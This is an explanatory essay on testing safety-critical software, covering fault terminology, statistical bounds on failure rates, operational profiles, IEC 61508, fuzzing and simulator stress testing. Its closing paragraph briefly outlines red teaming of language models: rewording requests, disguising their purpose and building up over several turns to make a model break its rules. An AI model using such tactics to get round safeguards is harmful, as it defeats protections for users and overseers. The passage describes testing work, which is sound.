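# Adversarial Testing and Statistical Failure-Rate Validation in Safety-Critical Software

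## Faults, failures and the two kinds of testing

Software is safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. Examples are the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, shut down a nuclear reactor or meter a drug into a vein. Engineers test such software to find and repair defects, and to estimate how often it will fail in use so that someone can decide whether to rely on it. These two purposes call for different tests, and the results support different conclusions.

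Suppose two teams receive the same infusion pump, a bedside device that delivers fluids and drugs at a rate typed in by a nurse. One team tries to make it fail by typing rates just above the permitted maximum, adding leading zeros, pressing "Back" halfway through an entry and unplugging the pump during an infusion. They find that if they type a rate of 0010 when the hospital's limit is below 10, the screen freezes as soon as they press "OK". At the end they hand over a list of such findings, with instructions for repeating each one.

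The other team tests the pump under ordinary use instead of trying to break it. It draws 4,600 entries at random from a year's records of what nurses programmed, replays them and checks each result. None fails, so the team can report with 99% confidence that no more than one use in a thousand ends in failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives this bound for a failure-free run of about that length.

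Both reports can be true of the same pump. If one in 100,000 real entries freezes the screen, a random sample of 4,600 entries has less than a 5% chance of including one. The adversarial testers cannot tell whether the freeze will happen daily or once a decade, because they chose their inputs for being unusual.

The teams are imaginary, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described the freeze in a February 2026 recall notice for Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump.

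The difference between the two reports matters again because of generative AI, models that learn from data to produce open-ended output such as text, images or driving plans. Testers keep finding inputs that make these models misbehave, but a hospital or transport regulator needs to know how often a model will misbehave with real patients or on real roads, and a list of bad inputs doesn't give that rate.

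### Terms, with a pump as the example

A fault is a defect in the software or its specification that some input can expose. A failure occurs when the system does something its safety requirements forbid. The defect in the Ivenix code was a fault from the day the company shipped it, and each frozen screen on a ward was a failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard source for these terms, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until an input activates it. They also define an intermediate stage, the error, as a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the system's external behavior.

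A fault can be in the specification rather than the code. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in heavy wind aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available. It overran the runway and hit an embankment. The specification allowed reverse thrust only when both landing gears were compressed, and according to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the software met that specification flawlessly. The specification was at fault because it treated the aircraft as airborne unless both gears were compressed.

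Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, advise testers to avoid the word "fault". When a program fails on some inputs and a programmer's change stops the failures, people call the changed code "the fault", though many other changes would have worked too. One programmer might fix the pump's freeze by stripping leading zeros as the nurse types, and another by rewriting the way the pump handles rates above the limit. Frankl and colleagues work instead with failure regions, which are sets of inputs that fail before a single repair and succeed after it. "Fault" is too useful a word to give up, but the number of faults a team reports depends on who did the repairs as well as on the program.

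Testing also requires a way to decide whether an output counts as a failure. Testers call this the oracle, and it may be a specification, an expert or another program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour as a bottleneck for automating tests. For an infusion pump, a tester can compare the flow with the rate on the display, but this check misses some failures. The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* include "key bounce", in which the pump reads one keystroke as several, so that a nurse programs 10 mL/hour and the device registers 100. If the pump then delivers 100, flow and display agree and the test passes. To catch the failure, the oracle needs to include what the nurse meant to type. An oracle that checks only for wrong doses would miss the freeze.

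A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as too much of a drug entering a vein or an infusion stopping. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and it can vary between cases of the same kind of failure. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, the harm from an interrupted infusion depends on how quickly staff resolve it, the patient's condition and how critical the therapy is. By 18 November 2025, Fresenius Kabi had reported two serious injuries and no deaths for the freeze and a separate battery problem combined.

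The more severe a failure is, the rarer it has to be. The National Research Council gives the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" only delays a train, so it might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours, while a wrong "go" might kill people and would be tolerable only once in 100 million hours.

Engineers state such limits in two units. A failure rate is the number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of use, and suits a system that runs continuously. Littlewood's example is aircraft flight control, with a limit of a one in a billion probability of failure per flight hour. Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a single use, drawn from real use, ends in failure, and suits a system that acts only when called on. His example is the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with a limit of one failure in a thousand demands.

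Converting failures per demand into failures per year requires knowing how often demands occur. If a protection system fails once in a thousand demands and its designers expect ten demands a year, they can expect one failure in a century. If demands actually occur every day, the same software will fail about once in three years.

### Why a fixed fault has a probability

The same probabilistic measures of reliability apply to software as to hardware, although engineers often say that hardware fails randomly and software fails systematically. Littlewood calls this distinction very misleading. Hardware parts wear out at unpredictable moments, whereas a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when the next such input will arrive, so nobody knows when the software will next fail.

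The missing piece is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Write Q(t) for the probability that the next use presents input t. Then, in the model that Frankl and colleagues use, the probability of failure on demand is

θ = Σ Q(t), summed over every input t on which the program fails.

The code determines which inputs go into the sum. The users determine how much each one weighs.

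How often the same software fails can depend on its users, as some invented figures show. In one hospital, nurses type two leading zeros in one entry out of 2,000, and one in fifty of those entries exceeds the drug limit, so the freeze occurs in one use in 100,000. In a second hospital, staff have learned to fill all four digits of the field, and one entry in twenty starts with two zeros. If one in fifty of those entries also exceeds the limit, the freeze occurs in one use in 1,000, which is a hundred times as often.

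For this reason Littlewood insists that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and he knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The guidance software was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

An input can also include more than the digits on the screen. Drug Topics' *Beware double key bounce errors* describes a nurse who found a pump delivering the sedative propofol at 225 mL/hour instead of 25. She thought she had held the 2 key down too long, but she could not reproduce the error when she tested the pump. Hospitals reproduced such double entries only by pressing a key softly or partially for a time. If the trigger is finger pressure, a log of programmed rates does not record it, and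 a team that replays the log will never reproduce the failure, however large its sample. Avižienis and colleagues think that most faults left in large, complex software are similarly elusive because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

### A difference of aim

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of testing by their goals. Debug testing aims to find defects so that programmers can remove them. Operational testing aims to assess the software's reliability by running it on inputs distributed as they will be in real use.

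They imagine both testers considering the same input. The operational tester selects it with the same probability as real use would, with no opinion on whether it will cause a failure. The debug tester selects it because experience suggests that the program will fail on it, without knowing or considering how often users will supply it.

Adversarial testing is the part of debug testing in which testers choose inputs because they seem likely to cause failure. When people or models attack an AI system in this way, developers call it red teaming. Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, also classify more routine work as debug testing, such as running every statement in the program at least once to meet a coverage criterion. Statistical validation uses operational testing to set a confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is a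 limit computed by a procedure that is right in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 99%.

Most techniques serve both aims to some degree, and random inputs alone do not make a test operational. In fuzz testing, for example, a tool runs a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs, which often exposes faults that other methods missed. But unless the tool draws those inputs from the operational profile, the share that crash the program does not estimate the failure rate users will experience. Operational testing also finds faults, though by accident, and tends to find first the ones users would meet most often. A later section discusses whether this makes the repaired program safer than a deliberate search for faults would.

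A tester hunting for faults reports a failure so that someone will change the program, but after the change, a failure-rate estimate made on the old version no longer describes the software in use. Fresenius Kabi issued version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix software to fix the freeze and the battery problem. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, that version introduced a new anomaly in which the pump can report a false battery-health value, typically 69%, and sound an alarm that shuts it down unless staff plug it in. The company had earlier told hospitals to replace the batteries of any pump at 70% or below. As of 30 April 2026, it had reported no serious injuries from the new anomaly. For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers it prudent to treat a repaired program as new and to count only the failure-free running since the last repair.

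### Certification and the three claims

Certification is a regulator's decision, based on evidence, that a product is acceptable for a stated use. In American aviation, the United States Code requires the Federal Aviation Administration to issue a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the applicable standards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the certificate includes the aircraft's operating limitations.

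Under the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA must weigh a device's probable benefit against the probable injury and consider its reliability and conditions of use, relying only on "valid scientific evidence". Because the decision depends on the conditions of use, a favourable decision about a pump on a hospital ward does not apply to the same pump in an ambulance if the maker never proposed that use.

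The evidence that a maker brings to such a decision can support three different claims.

The claim that a particular fault exists is the easiest to establish, because one repeatable failure is enough. The tester needs no operational profile and needs an oracle for only one case. Successful runs, however many, don't overturn the finding. Testing cannot establish the opposite claim, that no faults remain, unless the testers try every possible input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal the presence of errors but not their absence. The National Research Council explains this limit by software's lack of continuity. An engineer who loads a steel beam can infer how it will behave under slightly different loads, but a correct result on one software input implies little about the result on a similar one.

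Showing that the failure rate is below X takes more work. The testers need a sample that represents the operational profile, an oracle they can trust on every case in it, and software that stays the same throughout. A single failure weakens the bound they can state but does not refute the claim. A long list of known faults does not refute it either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Littlewood reproduces data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program with many such faults can still fail rarely, and much less often than a program whose only fault causes a failure every week.

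Development assurance is evidence that software was built and checked properly, based on how its makers wrote the requirements, reviewed the code and tested it. Engineers depend on this evidence where the failure rate they need is too low to measure. The committee behind DO-178B, the 1992 aviation software standard, examined methods for estimating the probability of remaining software errors, found none that gave enough confidence, and set no numerical requirement.

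Littlewood agrees that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software, but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Some certification schemes imply that following their strictest process gives confidence in a failure rate below one per billion hours. A National Research Council committee wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

Development assurance has a better record in service than this criticism might suggest. Littlewood himself cites recent civil aircraft, whose safety records bore out what engineers had claimed before the aircraft entered service, but he also cites Ariane 5, where engineers who were no less competent got it wrong. Records of the development process can also show that the software in the field is the same software that was tested, which no test result can show. Without these records, a regulator cannot tell whether a list of faults, or a bound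 on a failure rate, applies to the product on sale.

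## Estimating a failure rate from test results

The team that replayed 4,600 pump entries without a failure claimed, with 99% confidence, that the pump fails in no more than one use in a thousand. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a pump that fails once in a thousand uses, the chance of 4,600 successes in a row is 0.999^4,600, or about 1%, and a worse pump has a smaller chance. If the team makes its claim only after 4,600 uses without a failure, a pump that is worse than the limit has at most about a 1% chance of passing.

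To find the number of failure-free tests for any limit p and confidence C, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the required number of tests is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while making the failure-rate limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

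For a system that runs continuously, hours replace tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, get from one to the other by counting inputs. A program that reads K inputs an hour processes Kt of them in t hours, so it survives with probability (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−Kpt) when p is small. If λ stands for Kp, the failure rate per hour, the failure-free running time comes to

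t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

A team can also plan to tolerate one failure. The chance of at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), and setting this to 5% gives n of about 4.7/p, or 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 for a limit of one in a thousand. The team has to choose this plan before it starts testing. If it plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure and only then decides to run another 1,700, its chance of passing a pump whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to almost 8%. If it stops at 3,000 with one failure, it can claim a limit of about 1.6 in a thousand.

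| Limit on failures | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | 4,600 uses | 4,700 uses |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses | 46,000 uses | 47,000 uses |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) | 470,000 hours (54 years) |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) | 47 million hours (5,400 years) |
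| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (541,000 years) |

These are minimum figures, and software that meets the limit can still fail the test. A pump that fails once in 2,000 uses has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 uses without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit both the chance of rejecting good software and the chance of accepting bad software. With each chance set at 5%, it takes about 31,500 tests to tell a pump that fails once in 2,000 uses from one that fails once in 1,000.

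### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

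Butler and Finelli considered ways to shorten the test for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy of the system on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once reduces the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 reduces it to 114 years. But Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

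Running the tests faster than real time helps only some systems. Flight-control software reads ten or more inputs a second. At ten a second, it reads 360,000 in ten hours, so the allowed probability of failure per input is only about 3 in a million billion. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the test runs no faster than the flight. But at the same speed, testing a system that reads one input a day would take about 16 months. Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and that testers also have to check whether the answer is right.

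Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. But a mistake in the test equipment or the oracle can hide failures however long the test runs, so the doubt is then about whether those are correct.

Programmers can also extrapolate from debugging. They record how long the software runs between failures, repair it after each one and fit a curve to the lengthening gaps. Such curves, called reliability growth models, can predict well at modest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over a series of repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would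 take about 340,000 years.

Real data show the same slowing. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them reduces the failure rate less.

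Engineers can also write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. A team that can't assume independence has to measure how often the versions fail together. These joint failures have to be about as rare as the target failure rate, so measuring them takes about as much testing as checking a single program against that target. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who watched them for 100 years would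 probably see no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that they were independent.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and changes with the evidence. It gives the probability that software that has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t hours without one, which is more useful to know than a confidence bound.

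Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. A program with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after a clean run the observer's belief in each value of λ is proportional to that number. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over those beliefs:

R(t) = ∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

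After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without one is one half. For example, after 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 is 91%, of another 1,000 is 50%, and of another 10,000 is 9%.

An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the software will end with a more favourable estimate, but Littlewood and Strigini show how much of that estimate comes from the opinion. In their example, an observer sees the software run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points. Evidence about how engineers built the software can justify a stronger starting belief and so shorten the test, as a later section discusses.

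In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can demonstrate, though other writers had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had shown how much testing each claim requires, and how much is practical depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that Sizewell B's target of one failure in a thousand demands was modest enough that statistical testing eventually demonstrated it with high confidence.

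### Tests that resemble real use

These numbers are valid only if the tests follow the operational profile. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Either tester could have got that figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

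For safety-critical software, even a small mismatch between the recorded inputs and those in actual use can invalidate the estimate. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records of normal operation do not include that mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces the combination, the software will stop performing its function, even though the customer's inputs match the supplier's records in every other respect.

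Some inputs are hard to notice. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, the satellite positioning system. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Nobody would have thought to include the GPS signal in a log of the program's inputs.

The profile is harder to write down for an AI system because the inputs are photographs, road scenes or conversations. For automatic train operation, Wiesbrock starts with an ontology, a structured list of the types of track, signals, weather, vehicles and people the train may meet. The modeller adds how often each item occurs and how some items depend on others, such as fewer pedestrians when it rains. An algorithm uses this information to calculate a probability for every combination of items, and testers draw their test scenes according to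 those probabilities. Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing the scenes into smaller classes until all scenes within a class are equally likely to cause a failure. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough profile is better than none.

When a system already has users, its logs can supply the frequency of each kind of request, though a short log leaves these frequencies uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos et al., 2026) expresses each frequency as a range. If m of the M requests in the log are of one kind, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s). The analyst chooses s, and a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With s at 2, two requests out of 10 give a range of 17% to 33%, and 20 out of 100 give 20% to 22%. The range accounts for the uncertainty of a short log, but not for later changes in what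 users request.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates how much the mix of questions can matter for a language model. The older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. Zhao also cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted another older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile that records what people ask but not how they phrase it can miss most of this variation.

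Zhao proposes judging a profile by whether it helps predict failures in later use. That is the right test, but Zhao says the full method has not yet been validated. Tunctürk and colleagues declared a profile for their experiment instead of estimating one from a log. For now, a failure rate for a language model depends on assumptions about its users that few people have checked.

### Trials that do not affect one another

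The formula multiplies the chances of success together, so each test has to be independent of the ones before it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. After the counter reaches 65,535, the next run returns it to zero and produces a wrong output. A tester could run the program 65,535 times without a failure, calculate a failure-rate limit of one in 20,000, and then see the program fail on the next run.

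Resetting the program to the same starting state before each test solves this problem, provided that the program also resets in use. Some nuclear protection systems do, which is one reason statistical testing suits them. Other programs need a more careful definition of a test. A temperature controller may store recent readings to work out how fast the temperature is rising, and Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of readings between two resets as a single input. For an operating system, the sequence of inputs may run from startup to shutdown. A log of millions of hours then contains far fewer tests than it seems to, and hardly any of them will ever recur exactly.

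Repeating a test on a language model raises a similar problem. Tunctürk and colleagues asked three models to read the hazard statements on the European Chemicals Agency's pages for nine substances, and submitted each page ten times to each model. Excluding three technical errors left 267 results. Because these results came from the same nine pages, they put the number of effectively independent results between 9 and 267.

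GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 runs. If these were 90 independent tests, the upper limit on its failure probability at 95% confidence would be about 3%. If they amount to only nine tests, one for each substance, the limit is 28%, and even that limit holds only if the nine substances were a random sample, which they were not. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, they could no longer tell whether letting the three models vote was better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

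### An oracle that misses nothing

A clean test means only that the oracle detected no failure. If the oracle detects a share d of failures, n clean tests support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(dn) at 95% confidence, not 3/n. An oracle that detects half the failures therefore doubles the limit, and 3,000 clean tests of the pump would support a limit of two failures in a thousand. An oracle that only compares the flow with the number on the display never detects a key bounce, so no number of clean tests can put a limit on the rate of that kind of failure.

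Ladkin and Littlewood require every failure to be detected, including those that other failures hide. False alarms are also a problem when the target is strict. Suppose a team wants to show that the failure rate is at most one in a million, and its oracle wrongly flags one correct result in 10,000. Three million tests will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to examine every alarm without explaining away a real failure.

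For language models, the oracle is often a person or another model. People disagree about what counts as a good answer, and Zhao notes that model judges can favour long answers, answers in a certain position or answers like their own. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share a bias. Zhao suggests having experts check a sample of the judged answers, then using the results to estimate the judge's error rate and widen the limit accordingly. This is more realistic than requiring a perfect judge, but the limit can be no more trustworthy than the experts.

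### Software that stays the same

A failure rate describes one version of a program. For a language model service, Zhao counts the model, the hidden instructions, the documents it can look up, the filters and the routing of requests as part of the version. A provider can change any of these without telling the user. Tunctürk and colleagues named two of their three models without specifying a dated version, so someone repeating the experiment later might test different software.

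The most common reason to change a program is to repair it. Suppose the pump passes 2,999 tests and freezes on the next, and a programmer corrects the code. If the repair stops the freeze and changes nothing else, the earlier successes still count, because the repaired pump would have passed those tests too. But the repair may have introduced a new fault, which the earlier tests could not have revealed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Littlewood therefore advised counting only the running time since the last repair.

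Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that failed ten times in the same time and had each defect repaired. Neither program has any known defects at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the repaired one to keep failing in new ways.

Restarting the test after each repair also has a weakness if the team keeps going until it gets a clean run. Suppose a pump's failure rate is exactly at the limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the repairs don't change that rate, the chance of at least one clean run in ten full tests is 40%. Seeing only the last test would mislead a regulator, so the maker should also report the failed attempts.

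### Do software failure rates mean anything?

Daniels and Tudor argue that software is either right or wrong, and that a Bernoulli process, which treats each run like a toss of the same coin, is a "fundamentally flawed" model of software failure. They make an exception for simple programs that keep no memory of earlier runs, such as some safety interlocks.

Besides the counter, they describe a program that can't handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours of correct running by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have been confident in it the day before it failed. They also object to adding up the hours of many copies, arguing that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show whether one copy will run for two hours.

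Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as a trial, and so never check whether their examples meet the conditions of the model they reject. The date is an input to the leap-year program, and the test used only past dates, so it provides no evidence about future dates. Littlewood and Strigini, in a 2022 letter, call the leap-year test a textbook sampling mistake. They think that Daniels and Tudor fail to distinguish between misusing a method, choosing the wrong model and lacking evidence, and that only the lack of evidence rules out a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

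Ladkin answers the objection about many copies by saying that a million trials on one copy are practically the same as one trial on each of a million copies. This is right if the software resets before each trial. If it does not, Daniels and Tudor have a valid point, because a counter that takes two hours to overflow will not overflow in a one-hour run. The length of a run is then part of the operational profile, so the test has to reproduce it.

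Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that code meets its specification, and the development standards for aircraft software, which do not assign failure rates to software. Tudor's company makes a formal-methods tool. Daniels and Tudor cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service was lost because software built to those standards failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this record is extraordinarily impressive, but point out that arguing from it is itself statistical, and that Daniels and Tudor never work out how much it proves about the next aircraft.

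The replies make the stronger argument in principle, because the examples show only that someone measured a failure rate badly, not that the rate is meaningless. But Daniels and Tudor are right that a failure rate is easy to measure badly. The GPS case shows that an honest developer can miss an input, and Ladkin himself says that engineers often misunderstand these statistics.

### The statistics in IEC 61508

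IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, accepts such statistics. Annex D of its seventh part gives non-mandatory guidance on judging existing software by its record in operation. Engineers call software that qualifies this way "proven in use".

The standard defines four safety integrity levels for safety functions, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a range of permitted failure probabilities. For a function that acts on demand, the SIL 4 range is one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. Software qualifies for SIL 4 at 99% confidence after 460,000 demands without a failure, and at 95% confidence after 300,000, according to the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from Annex D.

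These figures follow from the formula 4.6/p and its 95% counterpart, with p set at the stricter end of the band. To show only that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, 46,000 failure-free demands would be enough for 99% confidence, which is the number Ladkin and Littlewood give in their version of the table. Littlewood and Strigini complain that Annex D gives the confidence that the failure probability lies within a band, when a user only wants to know that it is below a limit.

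The larger problem is that the numbers are so easy to look up. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. That is more than enough by their table, but the table applies only if the new equipment presents the same inputs with the same frequencies as in the logged use. They see no plausible way to show that for an operating system. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter that discusses Annex D, rules out even a nearly identical input profile because software lacks continuity.

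IEC 61508 doesn't require anyone to measure the software's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that a safety function has a numerical target while its software can qualify through recommended development methods alone. Ladkin gives the example of a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures in decades. The software predates the standard, so to use the sensors in a new safety-critical plant, the company would nominally have to rewrite it by the approved methods, and the new program would have no operating record. The existing record could justify keeping the sensors, but only if the company can show which version ran in each plant, what conditions it met there and that someone would have noticed and reported a failure.

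## Searching for failures

If a pump freezes once in 100,000 entries, a team needs about 300,000 random entries for a 95% chance of seeing the freeze. A tester who suspects that leading zeros cause trouble can find it in an afternoon, because she types them deliberately instead of waiting for them to come up at random. Adversarial testers can choose inputs by hand or with a program.

### Boundary and robustness tests

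The tester starts with the specification, which gives a permitted range for each input. Programmers often confuse "less than" with "at most", so faults tend to cluster at the ends of ranges. For each input she picks seven values: the minimum, the maximum, the values just below and just above each of them, and one ordinary value. She changes one input at a time, runs the program and compares the result with the specification. Robustness tests add events that should not happen, such as letters in a number field or a power cut during an infusion. The tester ends up with a list of inputs on which the program violated its specification.

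With four fields, this plan takes 25 tests. Trying every combination of the seven values would take 2,401 tests, or 282 million with ten fields. Testers therefore tend to vary one thing at a time, and miss failures that need two unusual conditions together. A tester who exceeded the hospital's limit without typing leading zeros would have missed the Ivenix freeze. Boundary testing also relies on the specification being correct, so the A320 software at Warsaw would have passed.

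### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer needs a few sample input files, a copy of the program that records which parts of its code run, and a detector for crashes and memory errors. It picks a saved file, changes part of it at random and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer stores the changed file as a finding. If the file reaches code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes. Otherwise it discards the file and tries again.

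Keeping the files that reach new code lets the search advance in stages. Once a file passes a program's header check, its altered copies often pass too and can exercise the code that runs after it. The method also scales well. Böhme reported in *STADS* (2018) that Google's fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 open-source projects.

A fuzzer outputs files that each reproduce a failure. But it can find only failures that its detector recognises, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss a pump delivering the wrong dose. It also can't find failures triggered by inputs it never generates. Böhme notes that many fuzzers limit the size of their inputs, and that most do not vary the environment, such as the operating system or the date. A fuzzer that does not vary the date could run for three years on the leap-year program that Daniels and Tudor describe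 and not find the failure until 29 February.

### Searching a simulator

Aircraft and cars fail through a sequence of events, and almost any of them will fail if the surroundings are hostile enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any driver to avoid. The method therefore searches for the most likely sequence that leads to a failure, rather than any sequence that does.

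The engineers supply a simulator of the system and its surroundings, a definition of failure, and a model of how probable each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's step. The searcher is a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step it chooses a disturbance x while the simulation is in state s, and it receives

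- log p(x | s) for each step before the end,
- a fixed reward, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. Suppose one collision requires three gusts that each have a 1% probability, and another requires a single pilot error with a probability of 0.1%. The gusts contribute −13.8 to the score and the pilot error −6.9, so the collision involving pilot error scores higher if everything else is equal. The penalty d ranks safe runs by how close they came to failure. If it is too small, a likely near miss can score higher than an unlikely collision.

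Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The searcher could not see the software's internal state, so it chose the seeds that determine the output of the simulator's random-number generator. It built a tree of seed sequences and ran more simulations from the branches that had scored well, while still trying less-explored ones. It returned the best sequence it found, which engineers could replay to reproduce the near-collision. In another version, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor in parallel and rewarded the searcher for encounters in which only ACAS X failed.

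The results depend on the simulator and the disturbance model. If the model understates how often pilots respond late, the search will rank collisions caused by late responses too low. The standard reward treats all failures alike, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* does not distinguish a narrow miss from a direct hit once both count as failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adds severity to the reward for this reason. The system's failure probability is the total over every path that ends in failure, not the probability of the most likely path alone. A later section explains how to turn a simulator search into a failure rate.

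### Red teaming of language models

Red teamers start with access to a model, a list of behaviours it must not show and a judge that decides whether an answer breaks the rules. The attacker writes a request, reads the answer and tries again, perhaps by rewording the request, disguising its purpose or building up to it over several turns. The output is a set of conversations in which the model misbehaved, usually with an attack success rate.

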